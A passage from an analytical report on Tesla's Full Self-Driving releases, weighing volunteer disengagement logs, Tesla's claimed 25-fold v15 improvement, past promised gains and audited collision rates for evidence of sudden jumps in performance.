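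The size of v12's apparent improvement depends almost entirely on which earlier month is used as the baseline. In February 2024, soon after the first customers received v12, critical disengagements were 4.3 times less common per drive than in November 2023, but only 1.2 times less common than in March 2023. The February average also mixes v11 drives with those of v12's first testers, so it doesn't show how much either group changed.

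After that, the share rose and fell without much net progress until October 2025. Results were poor in July and August 2025 but recovered in September, a month before the first v14 release. No new major version explains that recovery, so it may reflect a change in who logged drives or which roads they used.

The fall after v14's release was larger and lasted longer. The monthly share averaged 6.1 percent in the first ten months of 2025 and 1.5 percent in the first five months of 2026, a fourfold difference. Averaging over several months makes the comparison less sensitive to a single good or bad month. It doesn't remove the effect of new contributors, and a change in the length of drives would alter the share even if the rate per mile stayed constant.

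### The highway figures of January 2025

The switch to learned planning on highways may have caused a jump in the tracker's figures. On 13 January 2025, Musk praised figures that put v13.2 at 724 highway miles between takeovers, up from 85 for v12.5, and wrote that "this is what exponential improvement looks like". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing*, found several problems with the comparison: city miles between takeovers had risen only from 21 to 40, v13 ran only on the newer computer, and the v12.5 average included highway drives under the old planner.

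These figures probably include less serious takeovers, although Hetzner calls them all miles per critical intervention. A version's combined score is an average of its highway and city scores, weighted by miles, so it must lie between them. For v12.5 that means between 21 and 85, yet Electrek gives 183 miles per critical disengagement and Roth gives 273. The figures are consistent only if Musk's highway comparison counted a wider set of events. An 8.5-fold gain in highway driving could therefore include many fewer wrong lanes and awkward merges, as well as fewer dangerous moments.

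The sample was also small. When Musk shared the figures, volunteers had driven v13 for only about 8,000 miles. Even if every mile had been on a highway, 724 miles per takeover would mean 11 takeovers. If 38 percent of the miles were on highways, as Roth's data imply, there were about four takeovers. By the time the sample had nearly doubled, the highway figure had fallen to 624 miles per takeover.

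Electrek called Musk's praise misleading because v13 was benefiting from years of development that Tesla had already used in the city. This is a good objection to exponential improvement, but it doesn't count against a jump, since a sudden benefit from replacing an old planner is what a jump from end-to-end driving would look like.

Hetzner reports that the improvement looks much more linear when measured from the v12.5 builds released after the highway switch. However, the large gain may simply have come earlier, with the switch. Suppose highway miles between takeovers were 60 with the old planner, 400 with the first learned one and 724 with v13. The switch would then have brought a nearly sevenfold gain, and v13 a much smaller one. The first two figures are invented, because neither Hetzner nor Electrek gives separate figures for v12.5 before and after the switch. Such figures for the same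 HW4 drivers could provide the tracker's best test of what replacing a hand-written planner did.

### Two peaks for the same version

People quote two peaks for v14.1, 4,109 and about 9,300 miles per critical disengagement, because the figures cover different sets of roads. In Roth's code, 4,109 is the figure for city driving and 9,263 is the figure for all roads, although he mistakenly describes the larger one as city miles in his text. The larger figure is close to the 10,000 miles that Musk forecast in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

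The high score appeared after October 2025, the month v14.1 came out, so accounts that date the peak to October are hard to reconcile with the published scores. The first of these was 732 miles per critical disengagement, which Electrek reported late that month, after Tesla had sent v14.1.4 to more owners. It was based on just over 4,000 miles, which implies about six events. By 9 December, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Sandler was citing a rise from 441 miles to more than 9,200, according to SelfDrivingCars360 (2025).

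At 9,263 miles per critical disengagement, six disengagements would require about 55,600 miles. Drivers would have had to add about 51,000 miles to Electrek's sample without another critical disengagement. Even if v14.1 averaged one every 9,263 miles, the chance of driving that far without one would be about 0.4 percent. More likely, some of the first six were later dropped from the calculation. A driver could have changed an entry, or the tracker's filter could have removed the drivers who logged them.

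That filter excludes anyone with less than 50 miles. Roth applied it and concluded that it "changes nothing", because it never changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by more than about half a percentage point. But for v14.1, it raised that share from 99.4 to 99.8 percent, which cut the share of drives with a critical disengagement by two thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2 percent.

Roth's scores imply that drives averaged about 18 miles. The filtered data has one critical disengagement in every 500 drives, or about one every 9,000 miles. The unfiltered rate is around one every 3,000 miles. From v14.1 to v14.2, critical disengagements became 5.5 times as common per drive in the filtered data, but only 1.8 times as common in the unfiltered data. Much of the well-known decline therefore depends on excluding people who had driven v14.1 very little.

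The excluded drivers are also a biased group. Roth notes that some contributors had one critical event and stopped. If FSD makes a frightening mistake on someone's second drive, and they take over and never use it again, the filter removes both the driver and the mistake. Someone who has two clean drives and keeps using FSD stays in the data.

### New users, worse software or small samples

One of three explanations Roth considers for the apparent collapse after v14.1 is that the free trial of v14.2 brought in inexperienced people who took over more often. He rejects this because the 50-mile filter made no difference to v14.2. But at 18 miles a drive, a new user passes the filter on the third drive, so the filtered data still includes most of the trial users along with the early-access group. Comparing it with the unfiltered data therefore reveals little about how the two groups differ. A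 better test would follow the v14.1 drivers into v14.2. If their scores stayed high while the overall score fell, newcomers would be the likely cause.

Roth tests whether the software got worse by comparing drivers who used both v13 and v14. Among 17 of them, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and 12 did at least as well as before. If v14 had made no difference and every driver had moved up or down at random, 12 or more would have improved about 7 percent of the time. Roth concludes that the data don't support a regression. But his test can't detect a regression from v14.1 to v14.2, because his data for individual drivers combine all v14 builds, and v14.2 could be much worse than v14.1 and still better than v13.

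The 17 drivers are also an unusual set, because Roth treated the tracker's zeros as missing values and kept only drivers with at least one critical disengagement on each version. This excludes drivers who had critical disengagements on v13 but none on v14, whose results improved most clearly, as well as those who had none on v13 but some on v14.

The requirement inflates v14's rate more than v13's because critical events are rarer on v14. Suppose every driver makes 50 drives on each version, with a critical disengagement on 3.5 percent of v13 drives and 1 percent of v14 drives. Among drivers with at least one critical disengagement on each version, the average rates would be 4.2 and 2.5 percent. A 3.5-fold improvement would look like a 1.7-fold one, and the difference would be 1.7 percentage points, almost the same as the 1.6 points Roth found. His result is therefore compatible with a large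 improvement from v13 to v14.

The 23 drivers he could compare between v12 and v13 had a larger average gain, 3.7 points, but the median change was zero and only 11 improved, so a few drivers must have improved a lot. The share of drives without any disengagement rose by 16.5 points for these 23 drivers, compared with 1 point for the drivers who went from v13 to v14. If v14 was a jump for the latter group, it was in avoiding dangerous mistakes, with little change in how often they took over for other reasons.

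Roth favours the third explanation, small samples. When a version has only one recorded event, a second can halve its score, so he argues that v14.1's score came from a few unusually clean drives and fell towards its true value as more drivers joined. But v14.1's score hardly fell, since it was above 9,200 in December 2025 and 9,263 in Roth's data six months later. The lower scores belong to v14.2 and v14.3.

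The v14.1 sample must include about 500 drives or more, because a score of 9,263 requires at least that many miles. The average for all v14 builds, 1,950, is higher than the scores for v14.2 (1,642) and v14.3 (1,750), so v14.1 must have raised it. If the scores all come from the same set of drives, v14.1 accounts for 13 to 19 percent of the miles.

Roth says that a very wide confidence interval confirms his explanation, but the interval in his code runs from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, about 1.3 percent either side of the score. By Poisson counting, that precision would require about 21,000 critical disengagements in nearly 200 million miles, so the interval must measure something else. If v14.1 had one critical disengagement in 9,263 miles, the Poisson interval would run from about 1,700 miles to more than 300,000. With six at the same rate, it would run from about 4,300 to 25,000, and chance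 would be a poor explanation for the drop from v14.1 to v14.2.

Small samples may therefore have contributed to the spike, but the removal of low-mileage drivers and the mix of early users probably mattered more. The logs can't rule out some deterioration in the software, but they are better evidence of a lasting gain over v13. Roth puts that gain at five to eight times, although his own averages of 444 miles for v13.2 and 1,950 for v14 give 4.4 times.

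### When people change how they take over

In v14.3, the share of drives without any disengagement fell from 83.1 to 64.5 percent, while the share without a critical disengagement stayed at about 99 percent. Roth attributes the fall mainly to v14.3.2, in which Tesla had rewritten the compiler, the software that prepares the neural network to run on the car's computer. Drivers reported sudden braking and navigation failures. Comfort and route-following may really have worsened without dangerous errors becoming more common.

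But v14.3.2 also introduced structured logging of the reasons for disengagements, which may have made drivers more likely to record minor ones. The share of clean drives recovered with v14.3.3, but that release also changed drivers' incentives. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* reports that it shows owners how many miles the car has driven since they last intervened.

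A streak gives drivers a reason to leave FSD on. In InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak*, critics argue that drivers let FSD ignore signs or hit potholes to keep their streaks. One video from the record-holder shows his car driving over a large pothole and past a do-not-enter sign. Other drivers have found ways to regain control without ending a streak, such as pressing the park button while moving. If contributors to the tracker behave like this, disengagements can fall even if FSD's driving doesn't improve.

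Drivers may also take over less often because they have stopped paying attention. In Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it's making me dangerously complacent*, a long-time tester found his attention slipping after weeks with v14, which often drove him hundreds of miles without an intervention. A driver who isn't watching won't take over from an unsafe manoeuvre, and without a collision, there may be nothing to log. If v14 drivers missed half of the dangerous moments they would have caught with v13, the 4.4-fold gain in the logs would correspond to a 2.2-fold gain in the driving.

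## What developers report about their own releases

Tesla records far more driving than any group of volunteers, so its figures could resolve much of the uncertainty in the volunteers' logs. Its main published evidence for v15 is one number. According to the release notes of 21 November 2026, which Teslarati reproduced, a new vision encoder improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". The encoder, which Tesla trained on millions of internet videos, is the part of the network that turns camera images into a description of the scene.

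If performance had been doubling every year, a 25-fold gain over the first v14 would put v15 about 3.6 years ahead of the trend. That would be the clearest jump in FSD's history.

### What the 25 counts

Tesla has applied the 25-fold figure to three different measures. Its announcement on X promised 25 times better handling of safety-critical cases, while the release notes refer to interventions. Phil Duan, a self-driving lead at Tesla, wrote that v15 is 25 times safer than v14 across the fleet. Handling and interventions would improve equally if drivers took over every time the car was about to make a mistake, and never otherwise. For example, if a dangerous situation came up every 100 miles and v14 mishandled 5 percent of them, there would be one critical intervention every 2,000 miles. Cutting the 5 percent to 0.2 percent would increase that distance to 50,000 miles. But drivers also take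 over when the car would have coped, and many mistakes don't end in a crash, so the three measures can change by very different amounts.

Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention or said how many miles it counted. In *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Nedelea also asks how far the previous version drove between critical interventions, and under what conditions. Duan named v14 as the baseline but didn't specify the build, and v14 builds differ almost ninefold in the volunteers' logs.

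| v14 baseline in the volunteers' logs | Miles per critical disengagement | 25 times that |
|---|---|---|
| v14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | 26,000 |
| All v14 builds | 1,950 | 49,000 |
| v14.1 | 9,263 | 232,000 |

*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports Electrek's estimate of roughly 50,000 miles per critical intervention for v15, which matches the middle row. Tesla's next goal is unsupervised driving, which Elluswamy has said requires as many miles per critical intervention as people drive between collisions. Electrek puts that distance at 700,000 miles. To reach it, v15 would still need to improve about 27-fold, 14-fold or threefold, depending on which of the three rows is used.

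Auto.cz's *Tesla ukazuje, co její jízdní asistent plánuje udělat* reports analysts' objection that a 25-fold gain would mean v14 was much worse in these situations than Tesla had admitted. The multiple alone doesn't show this, because a good version could also improve 25-fold, for example from one event in a million miles to one in 25 million. Assessing the objection requires v14's miles per event, which Tesla hasn't published.

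The cause of the gain is also unclear. Crediting the encoder alone would require comparing two models that differ only in their encoders. Duan compared two whole releases, and Musk says v15 also has about ten times as many parameters as v14. If the encoder and the whole release each brought a 25-fold gain, the larger model and all the other changes would have added nothing. More likely, someone at Tesla credited the encoder with the whole release's gain, or Duan applied a figure from a test of the encoder to the whole release. In either case, v14 was already end to end, so the figure isn't evidence about the effect of replacing hand-written rules.

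### Millions of miles

Duan added that the difference is hard to notice on any single drive and shows only over millions of miles. The v14 rate of one critical intervention every 2,000 miles supports this, since 99 percent of 20-mile trips already had none.

Tesla also needs those miles, but customers were only starting to receive v15 when it made the claim. Earlier miles must have come from test cars and robotaxis. In July 2026, Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) put the robotaxis' total at more than 380,000 miles and reported that an early v15 had met all its internal targets, without naming them. Sina Auto, citing Tesla's robotaxi safety report, gives 10 million driverless miles by December. That may be enough driving, but driverless cars have no driver to intervene, so Tesla would have to measure the rate of driver interventions in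 supervised cars or estimate it in simulation.

No event rate appeared in the first weeks after the release. Tesla began sending out v15.0.2 at the start of December with nearly the same release notes as the first build, according to IT之家's *特斯拉 FSD v15.0.2 开启推送，有望优化泊车功能*. *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 on Tesla's shareholder meeting that week, repeated the 25-fold figure with the previous version as the baseline and gave no supporting data.

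Early drives of v15 are too short to show whether it has fewer events than v14. Nedelea describes a drive of about 25 minutes in which Sawyer Merritt, an early tester, found v15 more cautious around pedestrians than v14. The reviewer in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) wanted a few hundred miles before judging the driving. But at one event every 2,000 miles, even v14 would complete 300 miles without an event 86 percent of the time.

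### The menu that disappeared

With v15, Tesla also removed a source of data on why drivers take over. In v14, a menu appeared after each takeover with four reasons to choose from: Parking, Navigation, Critical and Other. According to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026), the menu stayed on the screen until the driver answered, unless the driver was on a phone call. Many owners were so annoyed that they pressed Critical every time.

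A few such owners could badly distort the count, because critical takeovers are a small share of the total. Suppose drivers take over 1,000 times in 100,000 miles, and 50 of those takeovers are truly critical. If drivers also report 10 percent of the other 950 as Critical, Tesla receives 145 critical reports, and v14 appears to need a critical takeover every 690 miles instead of every 2,000. If Tesla then sorted v15's takeovers by a stricter method, such as reviewing the recordings, the figures would improve 2.9-fold with no change in the driving. If the reported gain were 25-fold, the real gain would be 8.6-fold.

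Nobody outside Tesla knows whether these entries were counted in the 25-fold figure. Tesla may have ignored them because they were unreliable. Teslarati's reviewer doesn't know why Tesla removed the menu. He suggests Tesla could now use its own AI to determine why a driver took over, which might well be more accurate than an irritated driver's answer. But unless Tesla applied the same method to v14's takeovers, comparing the two versions would mix two definitions of "critical".

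The same release loosened the monitoring of drivers' attention in the faster driving profiles, which could lower the intervention rate by itself. Tesla lists this change as an improvement, and it may be one for owners tired of needless warnings.

### What became of earlier promises

Tesla and Musk promised multifold improvements for several earlier versions. The checks in the last column compare volunteers' scores for successive versions, so they have all the weaknesses described earlier.

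| Version | When promised | Promised gain | Measure | Baseline | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v12.4 | Mid-2024 | 5 to 10 times | Miles per intervention | Not stated | None; Tesla never released it widely |
| v12.5 | About 1 August 2024 | 2 times | Average miles between interventions | Not stated | About 1.5 times v12.3 |
| v13 | Autumn 2024 | About 5 to 6 times | Miles between interventions | v12.5, with no mileage given | 1.6 to 2.7 times v12.5 |
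| v14 | No known promise | None | None | None | About 4.4 times v13.2 |
| v15 | 21 November 2026 | 25 times | Critical intervention rate | v14, build not stated | None by early December 2026 |

The promised gain for v13 is inferred from Electrek's judgement that a 2.7-fold gain was about half of what Tesla had forecast. Tesla made such forecasts in monthly updates that began in September 2024. According to Electrek, the updates gave multiples such as "4x" but never the mileage before or after, and Tesla stopped them after two months, having missed several milestones.

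Musk forecast that v12.4 would drive five to ten times as many miles per intervention. Tesla then ran into problems in testing and held the version back, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data makes Elon Musk lower expectations* (2024). By 1 August, Musk was talking about doubling the miles per intervention with v12.5. Volunteers had logged only 1,591 miles with v12.5, at 331 miles per critical disengagement, compared with 181 for v12.3.6. The v12.5 figure rests on about five disengagements, so it is consistent with anything from no gain to a fourfold gain.

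Disengagements of every kind were a better test, because there were about 36 of them. Miles per disengagement rose from 28 to 44, a 1.6-fold increase (95 percent interval roughly 1.1 to 2.2), so a doubling was just possible. Electrek concluded that the promised five- to tenfold improvement was probably nonsense, and these figures support that, unless v12.5 lacked most of what had made v12.4 promising. Musk did lower his forecast before many volunteers had tried either version.

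The largest gain in the last column came with v14, the only version for which Tesla promised no multiple, so the size of Tesla's promises has been a poor guide to the gains that followed. But when v14 came out, Electrek (2025) estimated that Tesla would still need about ten times v14's performance to deliver full autonomy.

Measured in doublings, the gains in the logs for v12.5 and v13 were between 30 and 60 percent of those promised. Applying the same percentages to v15 would reduce its 25-fold gain to between 2.5-fold and sevenfold. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the v15 figure describes a finished release, while the others were forecasts. Still, a 2.5-fold gain would hardly count as a jump, since doubling every year would produce a 2.1-fold gain in 13 months.

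Musk has also promised improvements without putting a number on them. In April 2026, he said that v15 would far exceed human safety. Electrek scored his record on such claims as "0 for 3".

### How Tesla's number could be right and the logs disagree

Tesla has a good reason not to rely on drivers' takeovers. A driver who brakes at the first sign of trouble prevents the failure, and a developer can't tell from the log whether the car would have braked by itself half a second later. The developer can find out by rebuilding the scene in a simulator from the car's recordings and running the old version without the driver, then running the new version from the same position.

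Suppose engineers find that, in 1,000 critical takeovers with v14, the car would have crashed in 400 and coped in 600 if the driver hadn't intervened. If v15 would crash in only 16 of those 400, it reduces crashes 25-fold. But drivers on the road can't tell which situations the car would survive. If they keep taking over in the 600 that v14 could already handle, critical takeovers fall only from 1,000 to 616, or 1.6-fold. Volunteers' logs would therefore greatly understate the improvement, at least until the volunteers learned to trust the car.

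Tesla hasn't said that it calculated the figure of 25 this way, and the method favours the new version because every scene in the set is one where a driver took over from v14. If v15 makes new mistakes in places where v14 drove well, the set leaves them out because no driver took over from v14 there. With 80 such mistakes over the same miles, v15 would crash 96 times instead of 16, and the real gain would be 4.2-fold. Diffusion Planner had the same advantage in simulation on scenes chosen because they were hard for a rule-based rival.

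Chance also makes the new version look better than it is. Some scenes are in the set only because v14 was unlucky, with a slightly late detection or an awkward camera angle. If v14 ran the 400 scenes again with small variations and crashed in only 200, the fair comparison would be 200 crashes against 16, a 12.5-fold gain before counting any new mistakes. A developer can correct for this by rerunning the old version on the same scenes, and for the missing scenes by adding randomly chosen miles to the test.

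Tesla could do both, since it has the recordings. In 2025 it claimed 4.5 billion miles of FSD driving. In August 2024, when it claimed 1.6 billion, Electrek found about 150,000 miles in the volunteers' logs, less than a hundredth of one percent of Tesla's total. Electrek accepts that Tesla worries about critics seizing on every regression, and that the company describes development as two steps forward and one step back. Those are reasons to be careful with monthly figures, but they don't explain why Tesla would publish a multiple and withhold the two numbers behind it.

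### Other developers that moved to learned driving

Like Tesla's software, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, openpilot, has moved towards end-to-end driving over a series of releases, as have the systems of the Chinese carmakers Li Auto and XPeng. Waymo has used learned models for a growing share of its driving. The comparison leaves out all four for lack of first-hand figures covering releases both before and after the change. It also leaves out Wayve, which started with end-to-end driving and so has no hand-written release to serve as a baseline.

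Research by these companies can't replace such figures. The scaling studies involving Li Auto and Waymo measured research models in simulation, and neither compared a company's last hand-written release with its first learned one.

Electrek gives an average of 95,000 miles between interventions for Waymo, hundreds of times the volunteers' figures for FSD that summer. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Waymo's cars drive in a limited area and its staff count interventions differently from FSD owners. Waymo's figure also describes only one point in time, so it can't show whether Waymo reached it steadily or in one step.

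A useful report from Li Auto or XPeng would give kilometres per intervention for the last release with a hand-written planner and the first without one, measured on the same roads and with the same instructions to drivers. Reporting only how many times better the newer release did would leave out as much information as Tesla's multiple does.

The developer-reported numbers on sudden gains in this section therefore come from Tesla. None of the promises in the table compares v11 with v12, the releases before and after the switch in city driving. The v13 promise is the closest to such a comparison, because many v12.5 cars still had the older highway code. If Tesla's baseline included those cars, some of the promised gain would have come from replacing that code.

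### Why published gains tend to be large

Tesla sells FSD by subscription, at $99 a month in the United States, and improvement is a large part of what subscribers pay for. At the shareholder meeting in December 2026, Musk said FSD had 1.7 million paying customers. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) reports that Tesla boasted of how many North American buyers opt for FSD and added, "and that was before v15". One milestone in Musk's 2025 pay award is 10 million active subscriptions, which would take about eight more years at the latest quarter's record pace. People at Tesla therefore benefit from a large improvement figure and have little to gain from explaining a small one, though this doesn't make the 25-fold figure false.

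Developers can truthfully report a large improvement by choosing a weak baseline. If v15 averaged 20,000 miles per critical disengagement, it would be 19 times as good as v14.2.2.5 but only 2.2 times as good as v14.1, going by the volunteers' figures. The mixed v12.5 average in Musk's favourite highway comparison was a similarly convenient baseline.

Developers can also choose which measures to report. Suppose a team tracks 20 measures and the new version is truly twice as good on each. Because the samples are small, the measured gains vary, with about two-thirds falling between 1.2-fold and 3.3-fold. If the measures vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically show about a fivefold gain. A marketing department that reports only that one will overstate the improvement by a factor of 2.5, even if nobody falsified a result. The bias would disappear if the company named its measure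 before the test and published the result whatever it was. Tesla came close to this by announcing targets in advance in its monthly updates.

Weak builds also leave little data. So few people drove v12.4 that volunteers could hardly test the promise made for it. Tesla followed v14.2.1, the build that misread road signs, with a corrected one that reached early-access drivers on 12 December 2025, according to Teslarati. Pulling a bad build quickly is responsible, but it makes progress look smoother than it was. Suppose a developer ships five builds. Three average 400 miles per event and collect 50,000 miles each, while two average 100 miles per event and are withdrawn after 1,000 miles each. The pooled average is 385 miles per event, which barely shows that two of the five releases had events four times as often as the others.

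## Collision rates before and after the switch

A car's sensors record a collision whether or not the driver thinks it worth logging, so collision counts avoid many of the disputes over which takeovers are critical. Collisions are much rarer than takeovers, though, and Tesla's fleet is one of the few with enough of them to compare one quarter with the next. Tesla has published collisions by quarter but not by software version, though release dates show roughly which version most cars were running.

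### The figures Tesla prepared for Europe

The quarterly counts are in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for its application to have FSD approved in Europe. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports that Tesla made it public before a committee vote due on 6 October 2026. The dashboard includes collisions in North America from January to October of 2024 and 2025, test drives on fixed routes, and several other studies.

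Tesla collected the data from its own cars. It froze the dataset in October 2025 and spent several months checking it with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The two looked for duplicate entries, compared collisions with the cars' records, and checked whether FSD or the driver had been in control. The audit makes errors in the counts less likely but doesn't show why the counts changed.

A major collision is one that triggers an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor collision triggers no such restraint but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault.

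All the FSD figures come from HW4 cars, so they don't have the mix of computers that complicates the volunteers' logs. The table gives minor collisions per million miles, with the number of FSD collisions in brackets. The manual columns cover people driving Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic braking. Urban collectors are the busier streets within a town. The data end in October, so the period Tesla labels the fourth quarter covers a single month in both years.

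| Period | FSD, highway | Manual, highway | FSD, urban collectors | Manual, urban collectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.22 (6) | 0.97 | 0.87 (5) | 2.34 |
| Q2 2024 | 0.41 (42) | 0.78 | 1.75 (47) | 2.15 |
| Q3 2024 | 0.43 (41) | 0.74 | 1.94 (52) | 2.08 |
| October 2024 | 0.55 (34) | 0.82 | 1.59 (31) | 2.29 |
| Q1 2025 | 0.45 (121) | 0.89 | 0.99 (90) | 2.27 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.36 (116) | 0.81 | 0.91 (102) | 2.08 |
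| Q3 2025 | 0.38 (170) | 0.79 | 1.14 (176) | 2.04 |
| October 2025 | 0.44 (75) | 0.91 | 1.04 (67) | 2.28 |

### No step on the highway

Highway driving is the cleaner test of replacing hand-written planning. HW4 cars used the older highway code through the second and third quarters of 2024, and most got the learned network in October. Excluding October, FSD had 83 minor highway collisions in 198.6 million miles before the switch and 482 in 1,206 million miles in 2025. The rates are 0.42 and 0.40 per million miles, a rate ratio of 0.96 with a 95 percent interval of 0.76 to 1.21.

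If performance had doubled steadily every year, the ratio would have been about 0.5, well outside the interval, so collisions fell by less than even a fairly ordinary trend would predict. In January 2025, Musk praised highway figures showing 8.5 times as many miles between takeovers. If collisions per mile had fallen as much as takeovers per mile, the ratio would have been 0.12.

People driving Teslas themselves have more minor highway collisions in winter, and the 2025 figures include January to March while the 2024 baseline doesn't. Comparing only the second and third quarters of each year lowers the ratio slightly, to 0.89 (0.70 to 1.14). The manual rate rose by about 6 percent between the same periods, and adjusting for that rise lowers the ratio to 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08). This range is consistent with a modest improvement, but still not with a halving.

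Major collisions are too few to add much evidence. There were 23 in the two quarters before the switch and 142 in 2025, and the ratio of the rates was 1.02, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.58.

The mix of people using FSD may have changed around the same time as the software, which would make the collision rates harder to compare. FSD's highway mileage on HW4 cars averaged 32 million miles a month in the third quarter of 2024 and nearly doubled to 62 million in October. Some of the increase probably came from new users, and some from existing users leaving the system on in traffic where they would once have turned it off. If the added miles were riskier, they could have offset part of a real improvement in the software.

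### Too few collisions to judge v12 in the city

The switch in city driving came too early for the data to measure it well. Tesla began sending v12 to customers in January 2024, so the first quarter mixes v11 with early v12, and the data include no earlier quarter to use as a baseline. FSD had only 12 minor collisions in 10.0 million miles off the highway that quarter, then 77 in 45.7 million miles in the second quarter.

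The collision rate rose from 1.20 to 1.69 per million miles after the switch to v12, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.77 to 2.6. On urban collectors alone, where the first-quarter rate is based on five collisions, the ratio is 2.0 and the interval runs from 0.8 to 5. Both intervals include 1, so the data don't establish that v12 was worse, but they also don't support a large immediate improvement.

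A free trial that spring also brought in people who had never used FSD, and total mileage on HW4 cars rose fourfold, from 37 million to 149 million miles. The newcomers' collisions could have hidden an improvement. Suppose v12 halved the city collision rate for existing users, and they drove the same 10 million miles as before. They would have had about 6 of the 77 collisions, and newcomers would have had the other 71, a rate of 2.0 per million miles. That is more than three times the existing users' rate and close to the rate for manual driving. The gap is large, but first-time users may well have been slow to take over.

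### A fall in city collisions around v13

FSD's city collision rate fell abruptly about a year after v12 arrived. On urban collectors, FSD had 1.75, 1.94 and 1.59 minor collisions per million miles in the three periods from April to October 2024, and 0.99, 0.91, 1.14 and 1.04 in the four periods of 2025. The pooled rate for 2025 (435 collisions in 422.6 million miles) was 0.58 times the pooled rate for 2024 (130 in 73.2 million), with an interval of 0.48 to 0.70. Manual driving on the same class of road had 2.14 minor collisions per million miles in both periods.

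Minor collisions per mile fell by 42 percent on both urban collectors and arterials, which carry through traffic, and by 41 percent on local access streets. The similar drops make it unlikely that the result comes from picking one favourable class of road.

The decline also looks more sudden than gradual. A single drop between October and January fits the seven urban-collector rates well, while a constant percentage decline from April 2024 to October 2025 fits them badly. The chi-square misfit is about 4 for the single drop and 16 for the steady decline, and chance alone would produce a misfit above 11 less than 5 percent of the time. These calculations assume that collisions follow a Poisson process, which is reasonable because Tesla found that FSD's daily collision counts varied only slightly more than such a process would predict.

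The drop coincides with v13, which reached HW4 customers in late November and December 2024. The data exclude those two months. City driving had been learned since v12, so the removal of hand-written city rules can't explain the improvement in v13. The 1.7-fold improvement also agrees with the volunteers' logs, where city miles between takeovers rose 1.9-fold from v12.5 to v13.2. On highways, the logs and the collision data disagree completely.

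By the definition used here, v13 is a candidate for a jump in city driving, though a fairly small one. The rate was roughly flat before and after it. But the earlier trend has only three points over seven months. If city performance had really been doubling every year, a fall of this size over the same interval would have been unremarkable.

New drivers and new routes could also explain part of the drop. Mileage on urban collectors rose from 26.8 million in the third quarter of 2024 to 90.7 million in the first quarter of 2025. If the original 26.8 million miles had kept their old collision rate, the added miles could explain the whole drop only if their rate was 0.66 collisions per million miles, 2.7 times lower than the old rate. Tesla credits v13 with encouraging owners to use FSD more in the city, and they may have started with the easy trips. However, monthly mileage on these streets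 had already doubled in October 2024 without a clear fall in the collision rate.

Major collisions, by contrast, give little evidence of a sudden drop at v13. On urban collectors, their rate was 0.93 per million miles in the second quarter of 2024, 0.49 and 0.51 in the next two periods, and 0.38 over 2025. The rate had therefore fallen by about half before v13 came out. That earlier fall could be chance, since there were only 48 major collisions in the 2024 periods, or it could be an effect of v12.5, which HW4 cars got first.

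### How supervision can hide better software

When a driver is supervising the software, a collision happens if the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver fails to correct it, or if another road user causes a crash that neither could avoid. Better software reduces only the first kind, and a less attentive driver can undo that reduction. The example below uses invented rates per million miles.

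| Version | Collisions it would cause unsupervised | Share the driver prevents | Collisions it does cause | Collisions others cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 500 | 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New, same attention | 50 | 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| New, less attention | 50 | 99.5% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| New, much less attention | 50 | 99.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In every row, the new version makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes as the old one. The collision rate falls by a factor of 1.8 if drivers stay as alert as before, but it doesn't fall if they miss one dangerous mistake in a hundred instead of one in a thousand.

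The 1.7-fold fall in city collisions may therefore understate how much v13 improved. If other road users caused half of the earlier collisions and kept causing them at the same rate, collisions due to FSD's own mistakes fell about sixfold. This explanation works less well for the highway result. If drivers stayed equally attentive, an 8.5-fold gain would fit inside that interval only if more than 70 percent of the minor highway collisions before the switch were unrelated to the software. The gain could also fit if drivers became much less attentive.

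Tesla has some data on attention, but none that compares versions. Its cabin monitoring detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 highway miles with FSD and 1.34 with manual driving, which counts against the idea that FSD makes drivers drowsy. The data don't show whether the same drivers watched v13 less closely than v12, or how fast they would react to a rare mistake after weeks without one. Tesla also argues that collisions fell while drivers were disengaging less often. That would be useful evidence of better software, but the fatigue study Tesla cites for the disengagement rates doesn't contain them.

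Individual crashes can also be hard to attribute to either FSD or the driver. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Model 3 that left the road in Texas and hit a house. FSD was engaged, and the car recorded a manual action by the driver before the crash. Under its five-second rule, Tesla counts such a crash as an FSD crash even if the driver's action caused it.

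### Twelve-month averages and v14

The audited data end just as v14 is released. The best available collision figures for v14 are in the safety report that Tesla has published since November 2025 and updates each quarter. The first edition listed 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles in North America, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) covers the February edition, and Teslarati (2026) gives its exact rates. The October figures come from Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*.

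| Edition | Major collisions with FSD | Miles with FSD | Miles per major collision | Manual, with active safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 715 | 3.65 billion | 5,109,476 | Not given |
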